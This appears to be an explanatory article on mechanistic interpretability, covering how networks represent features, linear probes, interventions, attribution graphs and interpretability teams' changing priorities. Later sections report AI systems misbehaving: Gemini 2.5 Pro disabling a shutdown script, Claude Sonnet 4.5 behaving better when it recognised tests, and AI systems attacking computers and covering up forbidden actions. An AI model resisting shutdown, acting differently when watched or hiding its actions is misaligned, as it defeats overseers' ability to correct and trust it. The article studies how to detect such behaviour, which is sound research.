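# Feature representations: finding where a neural network encodes a concept

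## What it means for a network to represent a feature

A feature representation is the set of internal states of a neural network that stands for one property of the network's input, such as being in French. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and machine translation. Programmers don't write their working rules by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of unlabeled numbers until the outputs are right. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, therefore start from the internal states and try to work out what each one stands for. They have no general method for this. Part of the difficulty is that people who look for a network's representation of French can mean different things by it, so evidence that settles one version of the claim may not settle another.

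### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that suppresses sums below some threshold. Each neuron outputs one number, and the list of numbers a layer produces for one input is the layer's activation for that input.

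A layer's activation is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. If the layer has two neurons, the point lies on a plane, with the first neuron's value along one axis and the second neuron's along the other. A layer with 4,000 neurons gives a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, which nobody can picture but which obeys the same arithmetic. The layer's activation space is the set of all its possible activations, with one dimension per neuron. In a plain chain of layers, the later layers receive only this activation, so they compute everything about the input from the point's position.

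Chatbots run on transformers, a type of neural network. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain how transformers work by following a single token (a word or piece of a word) through the network. The model first converts the token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its position but not the surrounding text. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which uses ordinary neurons to process that token alone. Each computes something from the vector and adds the result to it rather than replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream, and every token has its own. After the last block, the model turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token, and the scores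 into probabilities.

If "water", "mud" and "fish" come before the word "bank" in a text, the attention layers add information that marks it as a riverbank. The same word therefore has different activations in different texts and at different layers, so a claim about an activation in a language model has to specify the layer and the token.

### A set of points

Suppose a small network sorts texts by language, and one of its layers has two neurons. Each activation of that layer is a pair of numbers, and its score is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. Suppose also that the representation of French is the set of activations that score above 1. The activation (1, 1) scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so it is in the set. The activation (2, −0.5) scores 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so it is not, although its first number is twice as large. The activation (0, 1.2) has a larger second number than (1,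 1) but scores only 0.96, so it is also outside the set. No cut-off on either neuron alone would separate (1, 1) from the other two activations.

The pair (0.6, 0.8) is a direction in activation space. Its length is one, so the score measures how far an activation reaches along it. The points that score exactly 1 form a straight line at right angles to the direction, and the set is everything beyond that line. If w is the direction, t is the threshold and a is an activation, the set is {a : w·a > t}. The same formula works in 4,000 dimensions, where the boundary is a flat surface of 3,999 dimensions instead of a line.

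A score carries more information than a yes or no, and applying a threshold discards the extra information. But Beckmann and Queloz warn against reading the score as the amount of the property in the input. It may well track the degree of properties that come in degrees, such as loudness or redness. Being the Matterhorn doesn't come in degrees, so a high score for that feature is better understood as a measure of how strongly the model represents the input as involving the mountain.

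The activations that represent a property could fill a ring, a blob or several separate patches, since a set need not have a straight boundary. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), for instance, models activation space as a collection of local regions, each with its own few directions of variation.

### Content, vehicle and the word "feature"

Philosophers of mind call what is represented the content, and the internal state that carries it the vehicle. Here, the content is a property of the text, being in French, and the vehicle is the half-plane beyond the line in the network's activations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the distinction to interpretability researchers because they use "feature" for both. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two of the field's best-known papers.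 Olah and colleagues (2020) meant parts of the network when they wrote that "features are connected by weights", while Elhage and colleagues (2022) meant something in the input when they wrote of neurons "responding to a single feature". Both papers also use the word in the other sense elsewhere.

Identifying a representation's content and identifying its vehicle call for different research. The content is what the model represents, which might be the language of a text or only the presence of accents and certain letter pairs. The vehicle is where and how the model represents it, such as in a single neuron or along a direction, at the fourth layer or the twentieth. A researcher who has found a half-plane that picks out French texts has found a vehicle, but may still be wrong about its content. Neuroscientists have met this problem in the visual cortex, where certain cells respond to a bright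 patch next to a dark one. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that such a cell could equally well represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a bit of texture, since its activity correlates with all of them.

Even among people who keep content and vehicle apart, "feature" has at least three senses.

Some researchers use "feature" to mean a unit of the network's own algorithm. They think of a trained network as a compiled program, and of features as the variables someone might recover from it. This sense is the hardest to satisfy, because a network may not implement one clean algorithm. For example, a model that picks one of four reply templates (formal French, casual French, formal English, casual English) might hold two variables, language and tone, or four, one per template. Both descriptions predict the same replies on this task. The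 convincing cases come from small networks trained on mathematical tasks, and even these have been hard to interpret correctly. Researchers who analyzed a network trained on modular addition (the addition of hours on a clock face) first described one of its layers as multiplying sines and cosines, and found only later that it approximates an integral.

Most experimental work uses a looser definition, in which a feature is a salient property of the input that the model represents, and changing the representation changes the model's behaviour in a sensible way. The sentiment of a film review is a typical example. Sentiment can count as a feature under this definition without evidence that it is a basic variable of the program.

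Theoretical work often takes the features as given. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) weighs several working definitions of a feature, but its experiments feed the features to the network as separate input numbers and study how the network packs them into fewer dimensions. Results of this kind concern how networks store features and leave open which features a real language model has.

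Other authors use "feature" for the vehicle itself. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as any subspace of a network's internal representation space (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin) and leave experiments to determine whether that subspace means anything. It is less confusing to use "feature" for the content and "feature representation" for the vehicle. A feature is then a property of the input that the network computes, whether or not a person has a name for it, and a concept is a property that a person can name.

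### Freiesleben's two conditions

A definition that ties vehicle and content together comes from the philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a preprint of a book chapter that appeared in 2026, holds that a prediction model represents a learned concept C in a model part U under two conditions:

- Coactivation: U becomes active when the model meets instances of C.
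- Functional role: removing or manipulating U takes away or changes the role of C in the model's predictions.

In Freiesleben's example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve ordinary sums. He counts variables, parameters, mathematical relations and combinations of these as "model parts", so both a neuron and a direction with a threshold qualify. He also treats perfect representation as the exception. Networks learn concepts by degrees, just as a child may have learned to add positive numbers but still fail when one of them is negative.

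The coactivation condition is incomplete because it covers only instances of the concept. A neuron that is active on every text is active on French texts, and removing it may well damage the model's French along with its English, so it could pass both conditions. Requiring specificity rules out such a neuron. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate specificity with a unit that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. That response alone doesn't show whether the unit represents that bridge, bridges in general, or famous landmarks. To represent the Golden Gate Bridge specifically, the unit must reach its highest values only for that bridge.

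The two conditions make a workable standard if specificity is taken as implied. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts them as a working hypothesis for judging features that other researchers had extracted automatically from language models. It counts a feature as human-interpretable if the feature activates reliably on a concept in the input and manipulating the feature changes the corresponding concept in the output.

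### Why the existence of a set proves little

Some set of activations nearly always corresponds to French, or to practically anything else, so showing that such a set exists is not enough to show that a network represents French.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in transformers of the type behind today's chatbots, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with measure zero. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of landing in the measure-zero set, and gradient descent,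 the usual training procedure, never moves them into it. Exceptions have to be built deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical embedding vectors.

The experiments agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collision in any model or layer. They counted two activations as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. Their algorithm also rebuilt 100 test prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the activations at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small.

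For any property of prompts, the activations of all the prompts that have it form a set. Since no two prompts share an activation, this set excludes every prompt without the property. So there is a set for French, a set for prompts with an even number of e's, and a set for prompts that contain a prime number, even if the model can't distinguish primes from composites. The theorem also holds for the random weights a model has before training, so if the existence of such a set were enough for a network to represent a feature, an untrained network would represent every property of prompts.

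Baker and colleagues review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation". In the broadest usage, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so any non-constant function of some data represents those data. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The retina also represents which object someone is looking at, because its signals contain that information, although the brain needs many further steps to extract it. Similarly, an encrypted file contains its text, although the text must be decrypted before anyone can read it.

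This broad usage also leaves no room for mistakes. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. If a brain area responds the same way to faces and outlets, then in terms of information it correctly represents "face or outlet", and nobody has misperceived anything. Defining the representation of French as exactly the set of activations from French prompts has the same defect, because the network could never be wrong about French. If a straight boundary defines it instead, the network can make identifiable errors, since an English text full of French names may produce an activation on the French side.

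Accounts differ on whether activations must be able to misrepresent a property in order to represent it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists three criteria for activations to represent a property: they correlate with it, the model uses that information in its task, and they can misrepresent it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) responds to a similar list by Harding (2023) and drops misrepresentation, arguing that it explains nothing by itself and so need not be part of a test for representation.

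A useful definition, then, must require more than a set of activations: the set must have a simple shape, or later layers must use it, or both. The argument for simple shapes is that a neuron begins by computing a weighted sum, so a neuron in the next layer can make a flat cut through activation space in a single step. Neuroscientists reason similarly when they call information "explicit" if a linear decoder can extract it. Baker and colleagues regard this as only a proxy, because whether a format is usable depends on what the system using the information can compute, and several layers together can compute more than one. The linear representation hypothesis, which claims that networks represent features as directions, assumes the simplest shape and has known exceptions.

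### A claim that can fail

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, turn the requirement of a simple shape into a formal definition. Their complaint about earlier versions is that nobody could refute them. If the claim is that networks represent *some* features as directions, then a feature that turns out otherwise was simply not one of the some. So they fix everything in advance:

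- a model M;
- a location l in it, such as a layer and a token position;
- a feature f, given as a function y(x) that assigns the right answer to each input x;
- a distribution D of inputs on which to evaluate the claim;
- a loss function, which measures how wrong an answer is, and a tolerance ε for the average loss.

Write a(x) for the activation of input x at location l. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix of weights W and some offset b exist such that

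average over x from D of loss( W·a(x) + b, y(x) ) ≤ ε.

In the two-neuron example, W is (0.6, 0.8), b is −1, and the answer is "French" when the result is positive. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate, so a tolerance of 0.05 means at least 95% accuracy.

The survey's examples show that whether a network appears to represent a feature can depend on the feature chosen, the data and the location in the network. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained on its activations were 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black discs from white ones, but 99% accurate at distinguishing the current player's discs from the opponent's. Results also varied with the data for GloVe, an early set of word vectors. Vector arithmetic solved 75% of one collection of word analogies but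 under 30% of a larger one. As for location, the theorems that explain why linear structure should arise apply to the last layer of a language model, while experiments usually find it clearest in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained the mismatch.

When a concept is rare in D, a rule can satisfy the definition without using the activation. Suppose 2% of the texts in D are French. A rule that has all its weights set to zero and always answers "not French" is right 98% of the time, so it satisfies the inequality at a tolerance of 0.05. To exclude such rules, the tolerance has to be stricter than what they achieve, or the data have to be balanced.

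The definition covers only linear representation. It could be extended by replacing W·a(x) + b with another family of functions, and the claim would be as testable as before if that family were named along with the claim's other specifics. The family must be limited, because otherwise Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the inequality holds for nearly everything.

### Formation and use

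The inequality concerns only the path from the input to the activation. Lee and colleagues call this representation formation, and they say a feature has formed at a location if a simple function can recover it from the activation there. Representation use concerns the path from the activation to the output. To establish use, they require an intervention, which is a change to the activation that is specified beforehand and alters the feature. The model uses the representation if the intervention changes its output correspondingly.

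An activation can contain information that the network's output does not depend on, even when the activation has only two numbers. Suppose the next layer of the small network computes only 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second. That direction is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), so adding any multiple of (0.6, 0.8) to the activation leaves the layer's result unchanged. The output therefore does not depend on the French score, even though anyone can still read from the activation whether the text is French. If the next layer instead computes the French score, adding half of (0.6, 0.8) to the activation (2, −0.5) gives (2.3, −0.1), which raises the score from 0.8 to 1.3, and the network treats the text as French.

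In a real network, where the next layer's computation is hard to read, it is easy to mistake information that a layer contains for information that the network uses. Joshi and colleagues discuss the example of refusal, when a chatbot declines a harmful request. A classifier may be able to predict from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse, even if that layer plays no part in the refusal. This can happen when an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the refusal and the activations the classifier reads. Researchers can test whether the layer plays a part by changing its activations. If refusal changes too, they can conclude that the activations affect refusal under the conditions tested, but they still haven't identified the mechanism.

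Researchers disagree about which of the two counts as representation. Lee and colleagues call a feature linearly represented if it meets the inequality, whether or not the model uses it. Joshi and colleagues would conclude from the same result only that refusal is decodable from that layer, not that the model represents it there, and Freiesleben's functional role condition implies the same. Baker and colleagues do not rank the usages and hold that each suits a different kind of research. A study of what information survives to a given layer needs only formation, but an explanation of why a model gave a particular output requires use.

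## Why locating a representation shows what drives an output

Much of the interest in feature representations comes from wanting to know which property of an input led to an output. A bank may want to know whether its model approved an applicant because of the postcode. A safety researcher may want to know whether a chatbot behaved well only because it recognised a test. Outputs alone are seldom enough to tell, because several properties of an input could each have led to the same output.

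If researchers knew which region of activation space represents a property, they could test whether the property affects the network's output. The early layers compute the property and place the activation of any input that has it inside the region. In a plain chain of layers, the property can then affect the output only through the activation's position. A researcher can therefore move the activation out of the region, keep everything else about it the same, and let the later layers finish the computation. This produces the output the network would have given if it had not detected the property. If the new output differs from the original, the property influenced the original output.

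### Heatmaps and edited inputs

Heatmaps are an older way to explain an output, and they take less work to produce. They highlight the parts of an input that mattered most, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a text. A common method calculates how much the network's score would change if each part changed slightly, then highlights the parts with the largest effect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that arguments over what these maps explain returned when researchers began drawing similar maps from the attention layers of transformers.

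Suppose a heatmap of a loan application highlights the address, which contains a postcode and perhaps a flat number. One model might penalise poor districts and another might penalise flats, but both could produce the same heatmap. A finer map that highlighted only the postcode would not show whether the model treats it as a sign of wealth, of distance from the nearest branch, or of a rural home. A heatmap also cannot pinpoint some properties. The tone of a letter is spread over the whole text, and a fact that the network infers may not appear in the text.

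*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes why a network made a particular decision from how it solves a whole class of problems. Attribution methods such as heatmaps address the first question. Knowing a feature's region helps with both, because the region is the same for every input and a researcher can check whether the network's activation for a single applicant falls within it.

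Another option is to change the input. A bank could alter the postcode on the form, leave the rest alone and run the model again, without looking inside it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team found the cause of a model's behaviour this way, without examining its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and had been warned that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, so the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence. The model then complied every time.

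Editing the input works less well when researchers can't change one property without changing others. Making a letter friendlier also changes its words and length, and perhaps its content. Another example, from Nanda, Engels and colleagues, is that it is very hard to write a test realistic enough that a capable model won't recognise it as a test. Researchers can avoid needing such an input by changing the model's activations directly, but only if they know what to change.

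### A loan decision

Suppose one layer of a bank's model has two neurons. The model computes a score by multiplying the first neuron's value by 2 and the second's by −1, then adding the results. The bank approves any loan application that scores 2.5 or more. One applicant's activation is (2, 1), which gives a score of 4 − 1 = 3, so the bank approves the loan.

The two neurons contribute +4 and −1. These numbers are correct, but neither concerns a property of the applicant. Now suppose researchers have found that this layer represents how favourable the postcode is along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and income along (0.8, −0.6). The activation then consists of 2 units of postcode and 1 unit of income:

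2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1.2, 1.6) + (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1).

Multiplying each part by the output weights shows where the score came from.

| | Through the first neuron | Through the second neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | +2.4 | −1.6 | +0.8 |
| Income | +1.6 | +0.6 | +2.2 |
| Both | +4.0 | −1.0 | +3.0 |

Without the postcode part, the activation is (0.8, −0.6) and the score is 2.2, so the bank refuses the loan. The favourable postcode therefore changed the decision from refusal to approval, although it supplied only 0.8 of the 3 points. Switching off neurons would not have revealed this, because removing either neuron removes part of both the postcode and income signals. The score is −1 without the first neuron and 4 without the second.

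A property can contribute to a score without changing the decision. If the threshold were 2 instead of 2.5, the postcode would still contribute 0.8, but the bank would approve the applicant even without it. The result also depends on what replaces the property. Suppose the average applicant has 1.5 units of postcode. Replacing this applicant's 2 units with the average gives a score of 2.2 + 0.6 = 2.8, so the bank still approves at the original threshold of 2.5. Removing the postcode compares the applicant with someone whose postcode adds nothing to the score, while using the average compares them with someone from a typical postcode. Both comparisons are legitimate, so an explanation should specify which one it makes.

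Locating one feature incorrectly can also lead to a wrong conclusion about another. Suppose the researchers have the right direction for postcode but mistake the first neuron's axis, (1, 0), for the income direction. They would then split the same activation into 1.25 units of each. By their calculation, postcode contributes 0.5, and removing it leaves a score of exactly 2.5, so they would wrongly conclude that the bank would have approved the loan anyway.

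### Conditions for the argument

Locating a property's representation in a region of the network shows what drives an output only if the region tracks the property, the output depends on the region, and no other path carries the same information to the output.

The first condition can fail without changing any number in the table. For example, if (0.6, 0.8) actually tracks how long applicants have lived at their address, and people in favourable postcodes move less often, the explanation is false.

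Lee and colleagues call the second condition representation use. If the output weights were (4, −3), for example, the postcode would contribute nothing to the score, no matter how easily it could be read from the activation.

A real cause can look irrelevant if the same information also reaches the output by a second route. Suppose a third neuron holds a copy of the postcode signal and the output layer uses whichever copy is larger. Erasing either copy alone leaves the score at 3. Transformers have many such routes, since attention can copy information from one token to another and every layer adds to a shared residual stream. Nanda, Engels and colleagues list self-repair among the main obstacles to reverse-engineering a network. In self-repair, later parts of a model compensate for a part that researchers have disabled. The second route may also run through a different property, such as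 income. If people in some districts earn more, erasing the postcode signal still leaves information about the postcode in the income signal.

A changed output is therefore stronger evidence than an unchanged one, provided that the intervention didn't damage the rest of the activation.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this reasoning to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong property. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses, using the activations that Pythia-70M, a small open language model, produced for short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the right answer as well as profession did. When they tested the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated, it identified the profession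 correctly in about 62% of them, but its answers matched the person's gender in about 87%, which suggests it had mostly learned to detect gender.

To find the cause, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned list. They identified the vectors that most affected the classifier's answers and looked at the texts on which each was active. A person then marked the vectors that concerned gender rather than profession, and the researchers removed those from the sum. Accuracy on profession rose to about 88%, while the share of answers that matched gender fell to about 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. When they also retrained the classifier without the gender-related vectors, its accuracy reached 93%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

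The training labels could not have separated gender from profession, so the repair relied on someone recognising what the entries stood for. The fall to 54% also suggests that little information about gender reached the answer by another route. The test was favourable, however, because the model was small, there were only two professions, and the researchers knew about the unwanted property in advance.

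### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs, diagrams of how features affect one another while a language model responds to a single prompt. Its researchers first trained a replacement for the model's multi-layer perceptrons, built from units easier to interpret than neurons. They then ran a prompt through the replacement and held the attention patterns fixed. This reduced the remaining computation to sums, so each active feature had a definite numerical effect on each later one. The graph shows active features as points and their effects as arrows, with the weaker ones removed so that a person can read it.

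When given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The word "Texas" was not in the prompt, so a heatmap could have highlighted "Dallas" and "capital" but not the step that connects them.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and added features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". When they added features for Georgia instead, it answered "Atlanta". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, but the swap still changed the answer, so the Texas features must have outweighed that path, at least at the strength the researchers used.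 Anthropic reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried.

Attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they leave out why a model reads from one earlier token and not another. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined a case in which this omission mattered. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but when they added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

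An attention layer weights earlier tokens by comparing a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each earlier token. Goel and colleagues found that features for harm in the keys interacted with features for refusal in the query, which reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Turning down a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This is evidence that the model still had the right answer available, because turning down a refusal feature adds no facts about the question. The remaining 7% of errors may have other causes, and Anthropic presented the work as preliminary.

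Each of these explanations covers one prompt or one narrow task. A description that holds for every prompt would have to come from the network's weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why those weights could be hard to read even with a perfect list of features. Features affect one another through a residual stream that has too few dimensions to keep them all separate. Two features that are never active together on real text can therefore have a large calculated weight between them, which looks like part of the model's method but is irrelevant or even harmful to its behaviour. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens. Even after locating every feature, researchers would still have to find out which connections matter.

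### Doubts about decomposing whole networks

For years, many researchers hoped to decompose entire networks into features and describe how all the features interact. Two of the largest teams have since moved away from that goal.

Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction on December 1, 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that they were disappointed by progress towards complete reverse-engineering, both their own and other people's. One obstacle was superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Another was that models increasingly act over many steps and use outside tools, which greatly complicates the algorithm to be explained. The team had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, whose reconstructions of activations still contained significant errors that showed no sign of going away.

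The team also decided that it had been wrong to judge sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations from few entries, since nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on these entries would cope better with unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers notice representations they hadn't thought to look for, such as whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The team now favours what it calls "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing a problem that matters for safety, trying the simplest methods first and measuring success on a concrete task, such as finding a goal that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

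This approach still uses internal representations. The team's main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector (a vector added to or subtracted from activations to change behaviour) that represented awareness of being in a test. They had derived it from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The rate rose to about 8%. If the vector changed only what the researchers intended, the model's recognition of the tests had been hiding some of its misbehaviour.

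That condition is hard to check because a model may stop talking about a test while its recognition of the test still affects what it does. Several other steering vectors stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead it to attempt blackmail, one of the misbehaviours under study. An intervention may also cause misbehaviour as a side effect. The researchers could get a useful result without understanding the whole model, but they still had to know what their vector represented.

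Readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed about the change of direction. One commenter objected that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would lead to. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. A third, a longtime sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, called the outcome entirely foreseeable. DeepMind's team had not ruled out ambitious reverse-engineering. It described this as one bet among several and wanted it to face the same practical tests as other methods.

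A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described how Anthropic's team had changed its own priorities. The team had historically focused on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because models' written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what they do. For instance, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on other people's computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

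Anthropic's team therefore wants to use activations to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in writing, and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used text descriptions of activations to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without saying so. Lindsey's team also continues basic research, at several levels of description, on how models think and how the effects of training generalise.

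A partial map of what a model represents can be enough for these purposes. Marks and colleagues only had to recognise the features for gender, and the Sonnet 4.5 researchers only needed one direction for test awareness. A partial map is weaker evidence that a property played no part in an output, because the property could have affected the output through another representation that hasn't been found.

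Some researchers think the larger goal is closer than these changes suggest. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons and circuits are its natural building blocks. If so, researchers could study them directly instead of first training a second network to separate the features.

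## Choosing what kind of region to look for

Most methods for finding a representation assume its shape in advance. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a sparse autoencoder describes every activation as a sum of vectors with fixed directions. If the assumed shape is wrong, researchers may miss the representation, or split it into pieces and mistake them for separate features. The main candidate shapes are half-spaces, subspaces of several dimensions, rings and spirals, clusters, convex regions, and the polytopes within which a network's computation is linear. These shapes imply different results when researchers push an activation further in one direction, average two activations, or add two changes together.

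### The linear representation hypothesis

In the French example, the region beyond the line is a half-space, {a : w·a > t}. An activation inside it can move any distance along w without leaving, so a stronger push should never make the network treat a text as less French. Half-spaces are the natural choice for anyone who accepts the linear representation hypothesis. In symbols, the hypothesis is that

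a(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)·w₁ + ρ₂(x)·w₂ + … ,

where each w is the direction of one feature and each ρ(x) is that feature's strength in the input x. Chris Olah of Anthropic spelled out two parts of the claim in July 2024:

- Composition as addition: a model represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: a longer vector means more of the feature, or more confidence that it is present. If a text is probably but not certainly about Monday, its Monday vector should be shorter.

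The strong form of the hypothesis is that networks represent all their features this way, and the weak form is that they represent some of them this way. A single counterexample refutes the strong form. Lee and colleagues consider the weak form impossible to refute, and they add that support for it doesn't accumulate easily. A result for one model may not hold for its successor, and two studies of "gender" may concern different features. For example, one may study the difference between "king" and "queen" while the other studies a model's assumptions about nurses.

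Park and colleagues (2024) made the hypothesis more precise for concepts that come in pairs. For gender, the step from "king" to "queen" should point the same way as the step from "man" to "woman", a linear classifier should be able to measure gender, and adding a vector should change it. They proved that these requirements coincide under a suitable way of measuring angles, but only at a model's last layer. Whether they coincide in other layers has to be tested by experiment. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering worked better when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. This suggests that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

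### Findings for and against

Lee and colleagues' survey gathers the published evidence by feature and model. These are its main findings:

| Shape found | Feature | Model | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Board state in Othello | OthelloGPT | 2023 |
| Direction | Sentiment of film reviews | GPT-2 Small, Pythia | 2024 |
| Direction | Latitude and longitude of places | Llama 2, Pythia | 2024 |
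| Direction | Golden Gate Bridge, deception, sycophancy | Claude 3 Sonnet | 2024 |
| Direction | Political perspective | Llama 2, Mistral, Vicuna | 2025 |
| Direction | Refusal, truthfulness, hallucination | Qwen 2.5, Llama 2 | 2025 |
| Linear relation | Facts common in training text, such as a country's capital | GPT-J, OLMo | 2025 |
| Concentric shells | Position of a token | GRU, an older type of network | 2024 |
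| Circle | Days of the week, months | GPT-2 Small, Mistral | 2024 |
| Spiral | Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 3 | 2025 |
| Spiral | Chemical elements | Llama 3 | 2025 |
| Clusters around centres | Handwritten digits; the word "an" | DINOv2; GPT-2 Large | 2025 |
| No linear relation found | Facts rare in training text, such as a company's chief executive | GPT-J, OLMo | 2025 |

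The studies in the table from before 2025 established that such structures exist, but in models that newer ones have long since replaced. Even the later studies can't show what share of features is linear, because researchers chose features they could name and mostly looked for them with linear tools. Lee and colleagues point out that a study that tries only linear methods can't rule out that a non-linear one would have worked better.

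The contrast between capitals and chief executives is more informative than another example of either, because one study found it in the same models. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that a linear map could take the model from subject to object when the two often appeared together in the training data, but failed when they rarely did. Nobody has established whether the frequency causes the linear structure.

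### The days of the week

The best-known counterexample to the strong form is the circle formed by the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that the activations for the seven days cluster at the corners of a heptagon, in calendar order.

On an ideal ring of radius 1, neighbouring days are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart. Put Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). A day's score along Monday's direction is its first coordinate:

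| Day | Score along Monday's direction |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

A threshold of 0.8 therefore isolates Monday in a half-space, and the same threshold works for each of the other days along its own direction. No single direction gives the day of the week, because scores along any line rise during one part of the week and fall during the rest. Recovering the order of the days takes two coordinates, in which the days form a ring. A researcher who looks only for Monday will find a direction but may never notice the ring.

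A ring also suggests that the points between two days are meaningful. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and the activations shifted towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. This is consistent with the ring representing continuous time.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested that interpretation, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved activations along it in equal steps at an early layer. The output barely changed near a weekday and changed quickly in between. The changes were smoother when they did the same at a layer close to the output, which helps to explain why earlier researchers had seen smooth behaviour.

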